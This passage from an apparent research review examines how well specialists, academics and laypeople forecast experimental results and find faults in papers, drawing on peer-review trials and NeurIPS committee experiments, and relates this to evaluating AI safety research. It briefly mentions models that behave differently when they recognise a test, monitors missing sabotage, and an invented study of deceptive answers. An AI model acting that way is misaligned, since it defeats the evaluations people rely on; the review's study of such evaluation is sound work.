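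Forecasters who did better on this trial question also did better on the other 14. Among online workers, an error 100 points smaller on the trial was associated with an error about 31 points smaller on the other questions, compared with about 10 points among academics. DellaVigna and Pope used the trial, along with confidence and time spent, to pick out the most promising fifth of the workers. Individually, these workers were nearly as accurate as the academics, and their averaged forecast was off by 73 points, compared with 95 for the academics in the same analysis. The trial was much less useful for finding people who could rank the versions.

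### A wider gap in Germany

*Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* (Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues, 2026) found a much clearer advantage for experts. The researchers first asked 3,133 German adults whether public spending on schools should rise. One group answered without any information, another first read that schools spend €7,300 per student per year, and a third could click to see this figure. The researchers then asked 127 economics professors and about 6,200 other adults to predict what share of each group would favour an increase.

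Of these adults, 1,024 made their predictions without help. Another 1,019 first read that 78% of respondents to a similar survey in 2019 had favoured an increase. A reference figure like this is called an anchor.

| Group in the survey | Actual support | Professors | Public | Public with the 2019 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 77% | 65% | 47% | 53% |
| Read the spending figure | 59% | 49% | 41% | 46% |
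| Could click to see it | 72% | 53% | 40% | 45% |

The professors' predictions were closer to the actual results for all three groups. They also got the order right, while the public reversed the last two by a single percentage point. This is weak evidence about ordering, because that margin is small and three groups can come in only six orders.

Grewenig and colleagues also conclude that the professors were better at predicting the effects of the information, but here the results are mixed. Reading the spending figure lowered support by 18 points, while the professors predicted 16 and the public 6. The chance to click lowered support by only 5 points, and the public's prediction of 7 was closer than the professors' 12.

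The public made surprisingly little use of the 2019 figure. Anyone who simply repeated it would have been within 1 point of the truth for the group without information, yet the average answer rose only from 47% to 53%. That is the result one would get by giving the old figure a weight of about a fifth:

0.8 × 47 + 0.2 × 78 ≈ 53

Forecasting 78% for all three groups would have been off by an average of about 9 points, compared with about 14 for the professors' averaged forecasts. The professors had not seen the 78% figure.

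The anchor raised all three of the public's forecasts by similar amounts, which brought them closer to the actual levels of agreement but barely changed the predicted effects of the information. An anchor can therefore help people predict how many others will agree without helping them predict how much information will change those people's minds.

### Paying for accuracy

Paying for accuracy improved the public's forecasts only slightly, which suggests that lack of effort wasn't the main reason they were poor. Grewenig and colleagues offered 1,040 other adults an extra euro for an accurate answer. These adults' average forecast for the group without information was 50%, compared with 47% without the payment, half the gain from the anchor. In an analysis that also accounted for education, confidence and reasoning, the payment reduced the average error by only about 1 percentage point.

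DellaVigna and Pope tried larger sums. Most of their online workers had a small chance of winning up to $100, but they promised 258 others up to $5 each, depending on accuracy. Someone who missed by 100 points on every version would get $4.50, and someone who missed by 300 points on every version would get 50 cents. The workers who were promised a payment were no more accurate than the others.

How forecasters are paid can affect what they report. DellaVigna and Pope reduced payments in proportion to the squared error, so forecasters could expect to earn most by reporting the average score they expected. They avoided paying only the most accurate forecasters because a contest can reward risk-taking. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) describes a scheme closer to a contest, in which 500 online workers forecast the results of games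 where players contribute to a shared pot. For each forecast, the most accurate tenth of the workers earned 50 cents and the next tenth 15 cents, while the least accurate 60% earned nothing.

Taking part in the experiment did little to improve people's forecasts in either study. Online workers who had done the button-pressing task were not noticeably better at forecasting its results, and Germans who had answered the spending question before forecasting improved by at most 2 points.

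### General training and narrow specialisation

In both studies, people with research training were better at predicting sizes, but it is less clear which part of their training helped. Economics PhD students matched the academics, and undergraduates were not far behind. In Germany, people with a university entrance qualification predicted 52% support in the group without information, compared with 44% for people without one. The useful skill may be fairly general, such as reasoning from numbers. When Grewenig and colleagues asked people how they reached their answers, 68% of the professors who replied described using knowledge or deduction, compared with 29% of the public. Members of the public who reasoned this way predicted 57% support. Professors differ from the public in many ways besides training, so neither study isolates the effect of training.

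Narrow specialisation made little difference in either study. The professors who specialised in education economics predicted 67% support in the group without information, and the others predicted 65%. For the other two groups, the specialists were about a percentage point further from the truth. Grewenig and colleagues take this as a sign that the professors' advantage comes from general forecasting skill, but only nine of them specialised in the field. The button-pressing experiment is much better evidence, because it included many academics and compared each one's predictions across subjects.

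*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) reports similar findings from a larger collection of 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, made on a website where researchers collect predictions of their results. Results were available for 66 of the projects. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in the field did not increase accuracy. More confident forecasters were less accurate, and forecasters on average expected larger effects than the experiments found.

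Specialists may still have an advantage in predicting how factors combine. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026), Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues asked 73 researchers, most of them doctoral students, which features of academic papers are associated with discussing racial or gender inequality. The 17 who had published on such inequality had no clear advantage in predicting the role of single features, such as the share of female authors. They did better than the others at predicting how pairs of features combine, which meant choosing from 78 possible pairs. For gender inequality, they averaged 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the others averaged −0.04. Their lead for racial inequality was not statistically significant, and Li and colleagues treat the pattern as a hypothesis for further tests.

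Specialists have also done better at forecasting changes in society. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the Forecasting Collaborative found that social scientists' publication record on a topic contributed to their accuracy, but their confidence in their own expertise did not. Past trends may be more useful for forecasting social change than for predicting how people will respond to an unfamiliar experiment.

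Specialists can also be hard to recruit. For the shared-pot forecasts, 71 researchers who had published on such games received invitations, and six completed the task. The other 47 academics who took part came from the website's general pool.

### Safety questions that need an order and those that need a size

Some decisions about AI safety require only a ranking. A funder who can afford to test two of six training methods wants to know which two are most promising, and a regulator with a small staff wants to know which models to examine first. If the button-pressing result from economics also holds for AI safety, a group of non-specialists could help with both decisions.

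Other decisions require an accurate estimate of a result's size. Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that succeeds at a dangerous task more than 20% of the time, and three models would succeed 12%, 25% and 40% of the time. A rater whose forecasts are all 10 points too low will rank the models correctly but wrongly approve the second. Size also matters when judging how much a model would help a novice build a weapon, how often a monitoring system would miss sabotage, or whether the best of several safeguards is good enough. The economics studies support using people with research training for these questions, but give little reason to insist on specialists in the exact topic.

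That conclusion might not hold for AI. In the 2017 version of their paper, DellaVigna and Pope warn that experts might have a larger advantage where institutional details matter, or where they can spend more than a few minutes on a forecast. Safety experiments often involve technical details that an outsider wouldn't know, and specialists may study a model for weeks before making a prediction. A later section covers forecasts of AI experiments, which test the conclusion more directly.

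Raters who need to predict a size can start from a known result, such as the previous model's score on the same test. The German study suggests that people will give such a figure too little weight. But AI models can improve a great deal between versions, so an old score may be a much poorer guide than last year's opinion survey.

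## Finding the faults in a paper

People can forecast whether a claim will hold up without saying what is wrong with it. A reviewer has to find a paper's errors, decide how serious they are, and turn those judgments into a score or recommendation. Most of the evidence on how well people do this comes from peer review, in which researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference decides whether to accept it.

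### Errors planted on purpose

To measure what share of errors reviewers find, editors at medical journals have planted a known number of errors in manuscripts and sent them to their regular reviewers. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent three such papers, one after another, to 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a general medical journal. Each paper had nine major errors of method and five minor ones. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about three in ten.

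Older trials gave similar results. In 1998 Godlee and colleagues sent BMJ reviewers a paper with eight planted weaknesses, and the 221 who replied commented on an average of two. The same year, Baxt and colleagues reported sending reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* an invented trial of a migraine drug with ten major errors. The 203 who responded found about a third of the errors, and 68% missed that the results did not support the conclusions.

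Reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than the rest. So although reviewers may notice more errors than they write down, since finding one fatal error leaves little reason to list the other eight, this can't be the main explanation for the errors they didn't report. Schroter's reviewers most often found biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who rejected the papers pointed it out, compared with under 40% of those who didn't. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context.

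Schroter and colleagues also assigned reviewers at random to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training. According to ASAPbio, which works to reform scientific publishing, both trained groups at first found significantly more major errors than the untrained group, but the benefit was gone six months later. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection.

Other attempts to train reviewers have been no more successful. According to *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, people who attended one journal's workshops liked them, but their reviews did not improve. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines four trials of training, feedback and mentoring, with 616 reviewers, and reports no effect on review quality. The trials' results varied and the estimate is imprecise, so a modest benefit remains possible. In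 2023 Hesselberg and colleagues reviewed ten trials for Cochrane, a network that summarises medical evidence, and concluded that training may make little or no difference.

### Students and professors look for contradictions

The planted-error trials tested a journal's existing reviewers. *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) tested a wider range of readers, from medical students to professors. They read a published article about a stem-cell treatment for heart failure. The article contained 39 discrepancies, meaning statements or results that could not all be true. For example, it gave a figure of 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient accounts for 0.5%.

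The 260 readers knew to look for discrepancies and to examine the tables and figures. They still missed 95% of the discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none. Even the most commonly noticed discrepancy was missed by 82% of readers.

Experience helped only a little. The number of discrepancies readers found had a correlation of 0.13 with the number of papers they had published and 0.22 with the time they spent reading. Medical students found fewer discrepancies than the other readers, but the median in both groups was zero. Readers who had published research and spent at least the median time on the task found 11.5% of the discrepancies.

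Finding many of the discrepancies required arithmetic rather than knowledge of the heart, so cardiologists should not have had a large advantage. Many readers also didn't do what Cole and colleagues had asked. Only 30% later said they had searched both main tables for discrepancies, and many had read the results for possible conclusions or compared the two groups of patients. Careful checking seems to be a separate activity from ordinary expert reading, and one that people tend to drift away from.

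Readers also notice different faults. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists independently read 100 trial reports. The study team eventually agreed on 479 discrepancies, and for 62% of these, only one of the three had noticed the problem. So when one scientist finds nothing wrong with a paper, that is only weak evidence that it has no errors.

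### Which reviewers write good reviews

Some journals rate every review they receive, so researchers can check what the best reviewers have in common. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, surveyed 306 reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Over four years, these reviewers had written 2,856 reviews, which 32 editors scored from 1 to 5.

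Academic rank, training in critical appraisal and experience of leading a funded project did not predict good reviews. Some other traits did, but only weakly. Working at a university-run hospital multiplied the odds of an acceptable review by 1.85. Since about 93% of reviews were acceptable, that would raise the chance from 93% to about 96%. When Callaham and Tercier combined all the traits, their models had AUCs of 0.52 and 0.53, barely better than guessing.

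Earlier studies, which Callaham and Tercier summarise, link better reviews to youth and training in statistics. At the BMJ, Black and colleagues (1998) found that reviewers under 40 and those trained in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews, but these traits explained only 2% of the variation in quality. Publication experience, academic appointments and seats on editorial boards had no detectable effect.

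Evans and colleagues reported a far larger difference. A reviewer who was under 40, worked at a leading institution, was known to the editor and did not know who had written the paper had an 87% chance of producing a good review, compared with 7% for someone with none of these characteristics. However, only 4% of reviewers had all four, and just three editors rated the reviews, using an unvalidated scale. Editors' personal acquaintance with reviewers they had chosen may also have influenced the ratings.

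These studies are better evidence about seniority and general training than about subject expertise. Editors at *Annals* choose reviewers whose knowledge matches the paper and stop using people who regularly write poor reviews. Everyone in the sample had therefore been screened for competence, and most were probably reading papers near their own subjects. We can't infer from these results how well a kidney specialist would review a paper on head injuries.

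### Novices at a machine-learning conference

Since a reviewer's CV predicts so little, an organiser could ask for a sample review instead. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues tried this for ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference (*A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, 2020). They recruited master's students, junior PhD students and recent graduates, nearly all from five large American universities, and gave each of them one unpublished paper to review.

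Stelmakh and colleagues invited the best 52 of the 134 people who completed a review to join the conference's reviewers. In most cases, the paper's own authors helped to pick them. Only 12% of those invited would have met the publication and reviewing requirements for volunteering in the normal way. During the conference, the novices could ask a senior researcher questions, and they received examples of good practice and extra reminders.

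The senior researchers who oversaw each paper then rated the reviews without knowing which ones came from novices. On a scale from 1 (below expectations) to 3 (above expectations), the novices averaged 2.26 and the main pool 2.08. Reviewers the organisers had invited for their experience or past performance averaged 2.11. The novices also updated their reviews more often after reading the authors' reply, in 61% of cases compared with 43%.

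The novices had some advantages over the main pool of reviewers. They reviewed an average of three papers each, compared with 5.4, and had asked for 99% of the papers they received, compared with 88%. Their papers also matched their own work more closely, averaging 0.88 on an automated measure, compared with 0.77. So they may have been closer to the subjects of their papers than the experienced reviewers were, even though they rated their own expertise slightly lower. The experiment is good evidence that people can review well without a long record, but it doesn't show that they can review well outside their subject.

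It is also unclear how much better the ICML novices' reviews were, because nobody counted the faults they found or missed. Their reviews were two thirds longer than the others, at about 4,760 characters compared with 2,860, and length itself can impress people. In a later experiment at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, Goldberg and colleagues padded reviews with useless text, and raters gave the padded versions higher scores.

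Stelmakh and colleagues changed selection and mentoring together, so they cannot separate their effects. Selection seems the more likely cause, since mentoring and training have had little effect at medical journals. As in DellaVigna and Pope's forecasting study, a short trial of the task was apparently more useful than credentials.

### Two committees, one paper

A reviewer also has to turn a list of strengths and weaknesses into a recommendation. To test how consistently its reviewers do this, NeurIPS has twice sent a random tenth of submissions to two separate committees. In 2014, the committees made different acceptance decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%.

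By 2021 the conference had grown more than fivefold. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 882 papers. Each committee had its own reviewers and senior members and did not know about the other.

| | Second committee accepts | Second committee does not accept |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 99 | 107 |
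| First committee does not accept | 96 | 580 |

The bottom-right figure includes 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. Together they accepted papers 401 times, and in 203 of those cases (50.6%) the other committee rejected the same paper. The 2014 figure was 49.5%, so the conference's growth had not made the process noticeably more arbitrary.

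The decisions were still far from random. If each committee had accepted 22.7% of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35% of papers, and each would have rejected about 77% of the papers the other accepted. The committees' agreement had a kappa of about 0.34. The experts who coded benchmark papers for Bean and colleagues reached 0.52, though they were answering narrower questions.

The disagreement probably extends beyond one conference. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates how noisy reviews were from 2017 to 2025 at ICLR, a similar conference. A simulation based on these estimates reproduces the 23% from NeurIPS.

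Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior members of the disagreeing committees what had happened. In 48% of responses, they called the paper borderline and said there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Some conflicts were about how valuable the work was or how much its limitations mattered. In others, one committee had found a serious fault that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work.

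The committees would not have agreed more if they had been more selective. One recommended 29 papers for special prominence and the other 25, but they agreed on only three. They also disagreed about which papers needed an ethics review. One flagged 23 and the other 22, again with three in common.

Even people who know a paper as well as anyone can disagree about its merits. When NeurIPS authors ranked their own submissions, co-authors disagreed around a third of the time about which of their joint papers was better.

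### Specialist verdicts as an answer key

Scoring non-specialists or AI systems by their agreement with specialists can be misleading, as the NeurIPS figures show. The two committees made the same decision on 77% of papers. Someone who rejected every paper without reading any would also have agreed with an average committee on 77%.

Perfect judgement would not have looked much better. Suppose that 22.7% of papers truly deserve acceptance, that each committee accepts this share, and that the committees make their mistakes independently. Let *s* be the chance that a committee accepts a deserving paper and *f* the chance that it accepts an undeserving one. The share of papers that both committees accept is then

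0.227s² + 0.773f²

The actual share was 99 out of 882, or 11.2%. This fits if *s* is about 0.68 and *f* is about 0.09. Under these assumptions, a rater who knew exactly which papers deserved acceptance would agree with a committee on about 86% of papers. On a test against one committee's decisions, that rater would score only 9 points higher than someone who had read nothing.

The calculation assumes that the committees make mistakes independently, but specialists read the same literature and may have the same blind spots, as DellaVigna and Pope suspected of the academics they studied. When two committees make the same mistake, they agree without being right, so shared mistakes would make each committee less accurate than the calculation suggests.

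There may also be no single right answer for the committees to find, because acceptance depends partly on whether a paper is interesting. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, attribute about half of the variation in reviewers' scores to subjective opinion. They also found that, among accepted papers, those with higher scores were not cited more later.

A specialist's verdict is more useful as an answer key when it concerns a specific fault. Whether a proof contains an error doesn't depend on taste, and anyone can check the error once a reviewer has pointed it out. But two NeurIPS committees twice disagreed about whether a flaw one of them found was fatal.

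### Closeness to a topic brings information and favour

Specialists know more about research in their area, but they also have more at stake in it. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) separated the effects of expertise and bias using about 100,000 applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. She treated a panel member as close to an applicant if the member had recently cited the applicant's work.

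Panels have permanent and temporary members, and the permanent members have more influence. Applicants might have many close reviewers simply because their work is good, so Li compared applicants who had the same number of close reviewers but different numbers of permanent members among them. She measured quality by later publications and citations, including those of applicants who did not get the grant.

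Influential reviewers who were close to an applicant's topic raised the applicant's chance of funding whatever the quality of the application, which is evidence of favouritism. They also made funding decisions follow quality more closely, so they seem to have been better informed. Overall, their information improved decisions slightly more than their favouritism harmed them. Li concludes that a funder who excluded everyone close to a topic might choose worse projects.

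In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 15 medical research proposals to 142 evaluators and hid the applicants' names. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise and to highly novel ones.

The two findings can be reconciled because the reviews were run differently. Li's reviewers knew who the applicants were and discussed them in a meeting, so they could argue for people whose work they valued. Boudreau's evaluators had only the text and scored it alone. Specialists plausibly see more faults in work on their own topic and also give more support to colleagues they respect. Boudreau and colleagues had no later results to check the scores against, so the harsher judgements may have been more accurate or just more severe.

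Average scores from panels that mix specialists and outsiders are hard to interpret. If specialists score a proposal two points lower than outsiders, they may have found a fault the outsiders missed, or they may apply a stricter standard to everything in their field. The specialists' written reasons can help distinguish these explanations, because someone else can check any fault they name.

### Patients on grant panels

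Some medical funders include patients and other lay people on their panels. Fleurence and colleagues (2014) studied the first round of grants from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, an American funder. Scientists alone scored 480 applications in the first phase. In the second phase, panels of scientists, patients and other stakeholders, such as clinicians, scored the applications that had advanced, met to discuss them, and scored them again.

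The scientists and the other members agreed little before the meetings, but their scores were much closer afterwards. Of the 25 applications with the best final scores, only 13 had been in the scientists' top 25 in the first phase.

Nearly half the list changed in the second phase at the institute, but that phase brought in different scientists and a face-to-face discussion as well as patients. About half of the accepted papers also changed at NeurIPS when one committee of specialists replaced another. The patients' own effect could therefore be anywhere from large to negligible. The scores also don't show whether the final choices were better. Patients may contribute most on questions where they know things that scientists don't, such as whether a treatment's outcome matters to people with the disease, but comparing overall scores cannot isolate that contribution.

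### Faults that non-specialists find

Non-specialists do best when someone tells them exactly what to look for. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) recruited 119 junior researchers, mostly doctors, who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial. Each completed an online training module and checked one manuscript using a tool that broke the task into short yes-or-no questions. The questions covered eight types of information that a trial report should include, such as how the researchers assigned patients and what harms occurred. The novices also compared the main outcome in the manuscript with the one the trial's researchers had registered in advance, since switching outcomes can hide a disappointing result.

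Two experienced reviewers provided the correct answers. The novices caught 86% of the incompletely reported items, while the journals' usual reviewers had mentioned 20%. The novices caught 61% of the switched outcomes, and the usual reviewers had mentioned 11%. Each manuscript had one novice and an average of 2.5 usual reviewers.

However, the novices wrongly flagged 39% of the items that were complete, compared with 23% for the usual reviewers. They flagged almost every manuscript for its reporting of harms, including 44 of the 48 that reported harms adequately. They were much better at checking whether a trial was registered, catching 89% of the problems and wrongly flagging only 5% of the sound reports. Checklists seem to work better for questions with a definite answer on the page than for questions about whether an account is full enough.

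Across all nine checks, the novices were right on an average of 6.39 and the usual reviewers on 5.03. Marking everything adequate would have scored 5.46, so the usual reviewers did worse than that. This is partly because the journals had not asked them to make these checks, whereas the novices had only these checks to make. The comparison shows the value of a narrow task and a good tool more than that of inexperience. A study may also be sound even if its report is incomplete.

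Laypeople can also notice some weaknesses without a checklist. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) showed short summaries of invented memory research to people with doctorates and to laypeople without them. Both groups had more confidence in studies with about 1,000 participants than in studies with about 10. The difference in sample size was very large, so the result doesn't show that either group could tell whether 100 participants were enough.

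### Faults that they miss

In the same experiment, people with doctorates considered replications and meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, more reliable than a single original study. Laypeople made no such distinction. Neither group rated studies higher for being preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plan before collecting data. That may not be a mistake, since Wiechert and colleagues cite evidence that preregistered findings do not necessarily replicate more often.

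Even when people recognised a stronger study, they didn't give it more weight. All the summaries suggested that a suspect in a fictional court case was innocent, but none of the signs of quality changed participants' judgements of the suspect's guilt. A regulator or journalist might similarly notice that a study is weak and still rely on its conclusion.

Flaws in a study's design are harder to see than its size. In *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010), 223 people eligible for jury service read about a court case in which an expert described his own study of witness memory. Some read about a sound study, and others about one with no control group, one with a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or one in which the experimenter's expectations could have influenced the results. Participants rated the study without a control group lower than the sound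 one, but did not mark down the other two flawed versions.

A reader can notice a missing control group from the description of an experiment, but to spot a confound they have to imagine what else could have produced the result. In the invented paper on deceptive answers, the result would be confounded if the questions asked after training were easier than those asked before. A layperson would see that the researchers had made a comparison and might look no further. A statistician or an epidemiologist would probably ask whether the questions were equally hard, even without knowing anything about language models.

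Finding other faults depends on knowing the field. Reviewers can't recognise that a result repeats earlier work unless they know that work or search for it, and a reader who has never heard that models behave differently when they recognise a test would have no reason to check whether this had happened. Chauvin and colleagues propose that junior reviewers screen manuscripts for missing information so that experienced reviewers can concentrate on what requires technical and subject knowledge. They have not yet tested whether experienced reviewers would then find more of the faults they now miss.

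## Why specialist knowledge improves some judgements and not others

In the experiments so far, publishing on a topic did little to improve people's forecasts about it, but some faults in a paper are visible only to readers who know the field. Psychologists have found similarly mixed results in other occupations and explain them largely by differences between tasks, because the same person can be good at one kind of judgement and poor at another.

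### Reliable cues and prompt feedback

By the early 1990s, studies of decision making had found experts biased and often wrong, while studies of cognition had found them better than novices at almost everything. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that the two groups of studies had looked at different kinds of work. The first had mostly covered people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. The second had concentrated on fields like physics, where the subject matter stays the same. He proposed that competence requires a suitable task as well as knowledge, certain psychological traits, cognitive skill and good strategies.

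*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) summarises Shanteau's evidence on expert performance. Livestock judges, astronomers, chess masters and accountants performed well, while stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors were in both groups. For example, an auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

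Klein had spent much of his career studying the successes of experts such as fire commanders, while Kahneman had spent much of his documenting errors in intuitive judgement. They had expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The situation must contain reliable cues to what is happening or about to happen, and people must have the chance to learn those cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

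Some nurses in intensive care units for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. They could learn this because infections have early signs, and a nurse who suspects an infection soon finds out whether she was right. Long-term political forecasting lacks such signs, and Kahneman and Klein cite Tetlock's finding that highly educated experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

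People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and his hunches came true because he didn't wash his hands and gave them the disease.

People who lack skill often feel confident anyway. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. The training school's statistics showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain.

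### How rarely reviewers find out

Kahneman and Klein describe the feedback that professionals such as intelligence analysts get on long-term judgements as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". They don't discuss peer reviewers, but the description fits them well. A researcher who reviews a paper usually learns whether the editor accepted it, and perhaps what the other reviewers wrote. She can see from this whether people agreed with her, but not whether the paper's claims were true. Someone has to repeat the study to find that out, and the result may arrive long after she has forgotten her reasons.

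Even the SCORE programme could check only a small fraction of its forecasts against replications. Suppose a researcher judges 20 papers a year and someone eventually tries to replicate one in 50 of them. Over a 30-year career, she would see 12 outcomes. If she were right about eight of them, she couldn't rule out luck, since guessing by coin flip would do at least as well 19% of the time.

Some of the feedback may mislead her, as the physician's did. If she recommends rejecting a paper about an unusual method and its authors then abandon the method, the method's disappearance will look like proof that she was right.

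Researchers get good feedback on other parts of their work. They find out within minutes whether their code runs, and within months how large an effect their own experiment produced. Research experience should therefore improve their sense of typical effect sizes more than their ability to tell which published claims are true.

### Testing the explanation

The experiments mostly fit this explanation. Academics predicted effect sizes better than online workers but had no detectable advantage on their own topics. In the COVID-19 study, experienced raters were individually no more accurate than beginners.

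The two conditions also help explain why simple rules do so well. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared human judgement with statistical formulas, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, people were more accurate in eight, and the other 65 found no difference. When cues are weak, people have trouble detecting them and apply them inconsistently, whereas a formula treats every case alike. In another study, Goldberg fitted a formula to the diagnoses of each of 29 clinicians. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Similarly, traders in the COVID-19 prediction market did not improve on the p-value rule used to set the opening prices.

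The most direct evidence about feedback comes from the Predicting Replicability Challenge, where automated forecasters became more accurate after the organisers released the first round's outcomes. Papers therefore seem to contain cues that a forecaster can learn from outcomes, although the teams may also have improved their methods in other ways. It is less clear that people would learn these cues from the same outcomes.

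Trials of reviewer training are weak evidence against the explanation. Some included feedback and did not improve reviews, but they lasted only a few sessions, and the feedback was about whether a review was thorough, not whether the paper was wrong. A better test would tell some raters the outcome after each forecast and withhold it from others. None of these experiments did this, so although the explanation fits known results, it has not yet been tested directly.

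### Cues on the page and knowledge from elsewhere

Feedback matters most for judgements that depend on recognising patterns. Other judgements depend on particular facts, which a reader must either know or find.

Any careful reader can check a study's sample size, notice a missing control group and ask whether the finding is plausible. Laypeople used all three cues with some success in the experiments. But specialists may know about problems that a paper doesn't mention, such as that its measure failed in earlier work or that another team has already disproved one of its assumptions.

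GPQA, a test released in 2023, gives an idea of how much specialist knowledge can matter. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be "Google-proof". People who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they identified in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even though they had unrestricted web access and spent over 30 minutes on average.

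Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. If people either know an answer or guess at random, the share of answers they know is

(score − 0.25) / 0.75

This gives 53% for the specialists and 12% for the non-specialists. Half an hour of searching evidently did not replace years of training.

AI systems have since passed both human baselines. According to LabIndex, a site that tracks test results, the best models scored 93–94% in June 2026 on a harder subset of 198 questions, on which specialists had scored 81.3%.

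The test widens the gap between specialists and non-specialists because it was designed to contain questions that outsiders can't answer by searching. Its questions also have agreed answers. Physics students solve many problems and can check their solutions, which is the kind of feedback Kahneman and Klein describe. Researchers judging whether a benchmark measures deception have no answer key to check against.

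### Choosing between two specialists

Non-specialists who lack the relevant knowledge can rely on a specialist, but specialists often disagree. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two experts to believe. He calls a statement esoteric if the novice can't check whether it is true, and exoteric if she can. In the invented paper on deceptive answers, the number of questions the researchers asked (100 before training and 100 after) is exoteric, but whether those questions bring out the kind of deception that matters is esoteric.

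Goldman suggests five indirect signs that one expert is more reliable than the other:

1. She answers her opponent's objections, while her opponent leaves hers unanswered.
2. More of the other experts agree with her.
3. She has better credentials, or people who assess experts rate her more highly.
4. She has less to gain from her conclusion.
5. She has been right more often in the past.

Agreement is useful only if the experts reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. Her endorsement is then twice as likely if a claim is true, so it doubles the odds, and a novice who started at 50% should move to 67%. The weight of a second expert's endorsement is the ratio

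P(second endorses, given that the first does and the claim is true) / P(second endorses, given that the first does and the claim is false)

Suppose a novice is 67% confident in a claim after one expert endorses it, and then a second expert endorses it too. If the second expert judges independently and equally well, he is twice as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false, and the novice's confidence should rise to 80%. If he endorses whatever the first expert does, his endorsement is equally likely either way, and the novice should stay at 67%, however many such followers there are. Goldman adds that people in the same field very often share influences, so a novice can't simply count how many experts agree.

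Interests are easier to check. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A reader can notice that the company selling a model also ran its safety test, even without understanding the test.

Goldman thinks past success may be the best evidence of expertise. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. A novice can therefore recognise an expert by her record of correct predictions, without understanding how she makes them.

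Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that these signs are relevant but argues that it takes expertise to apply them. A polished debater can seem to defeat a better scientist. To tell whether a consensus is independent enough, a reader has to know how much researchers should rely on one another, which varies between fields. Each side can accuse the other of bias. Success can also be ambiguous, since new brake pads that work well show that the mechanic can fit them but not that the old ones needed replacing. Levy concludes that people use the signs to extend their trust from sources they already believe to new ones, which doesn't help someone who started with the wrong sources.

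Levy is mainly concerned with persistent public disputes, such as those over climate change, in which some participants deliberately obscure the evidence. His objection is weaker when experts make specific predictions that anyone can check, such as whether a study will replicate. But the brake-pad problem also arises in AI safety. If a company's model causes no visible harm after release, its safety training may have worked, or the model may have been harmless without it.

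### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and missing feedback

Novices can use a track record only if someone eventually learns the right answers. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that alignment researchers often can't learn them. The paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is mainly about the risks of having AI agents do alignment research, but much of its argument also applies to human researchers.

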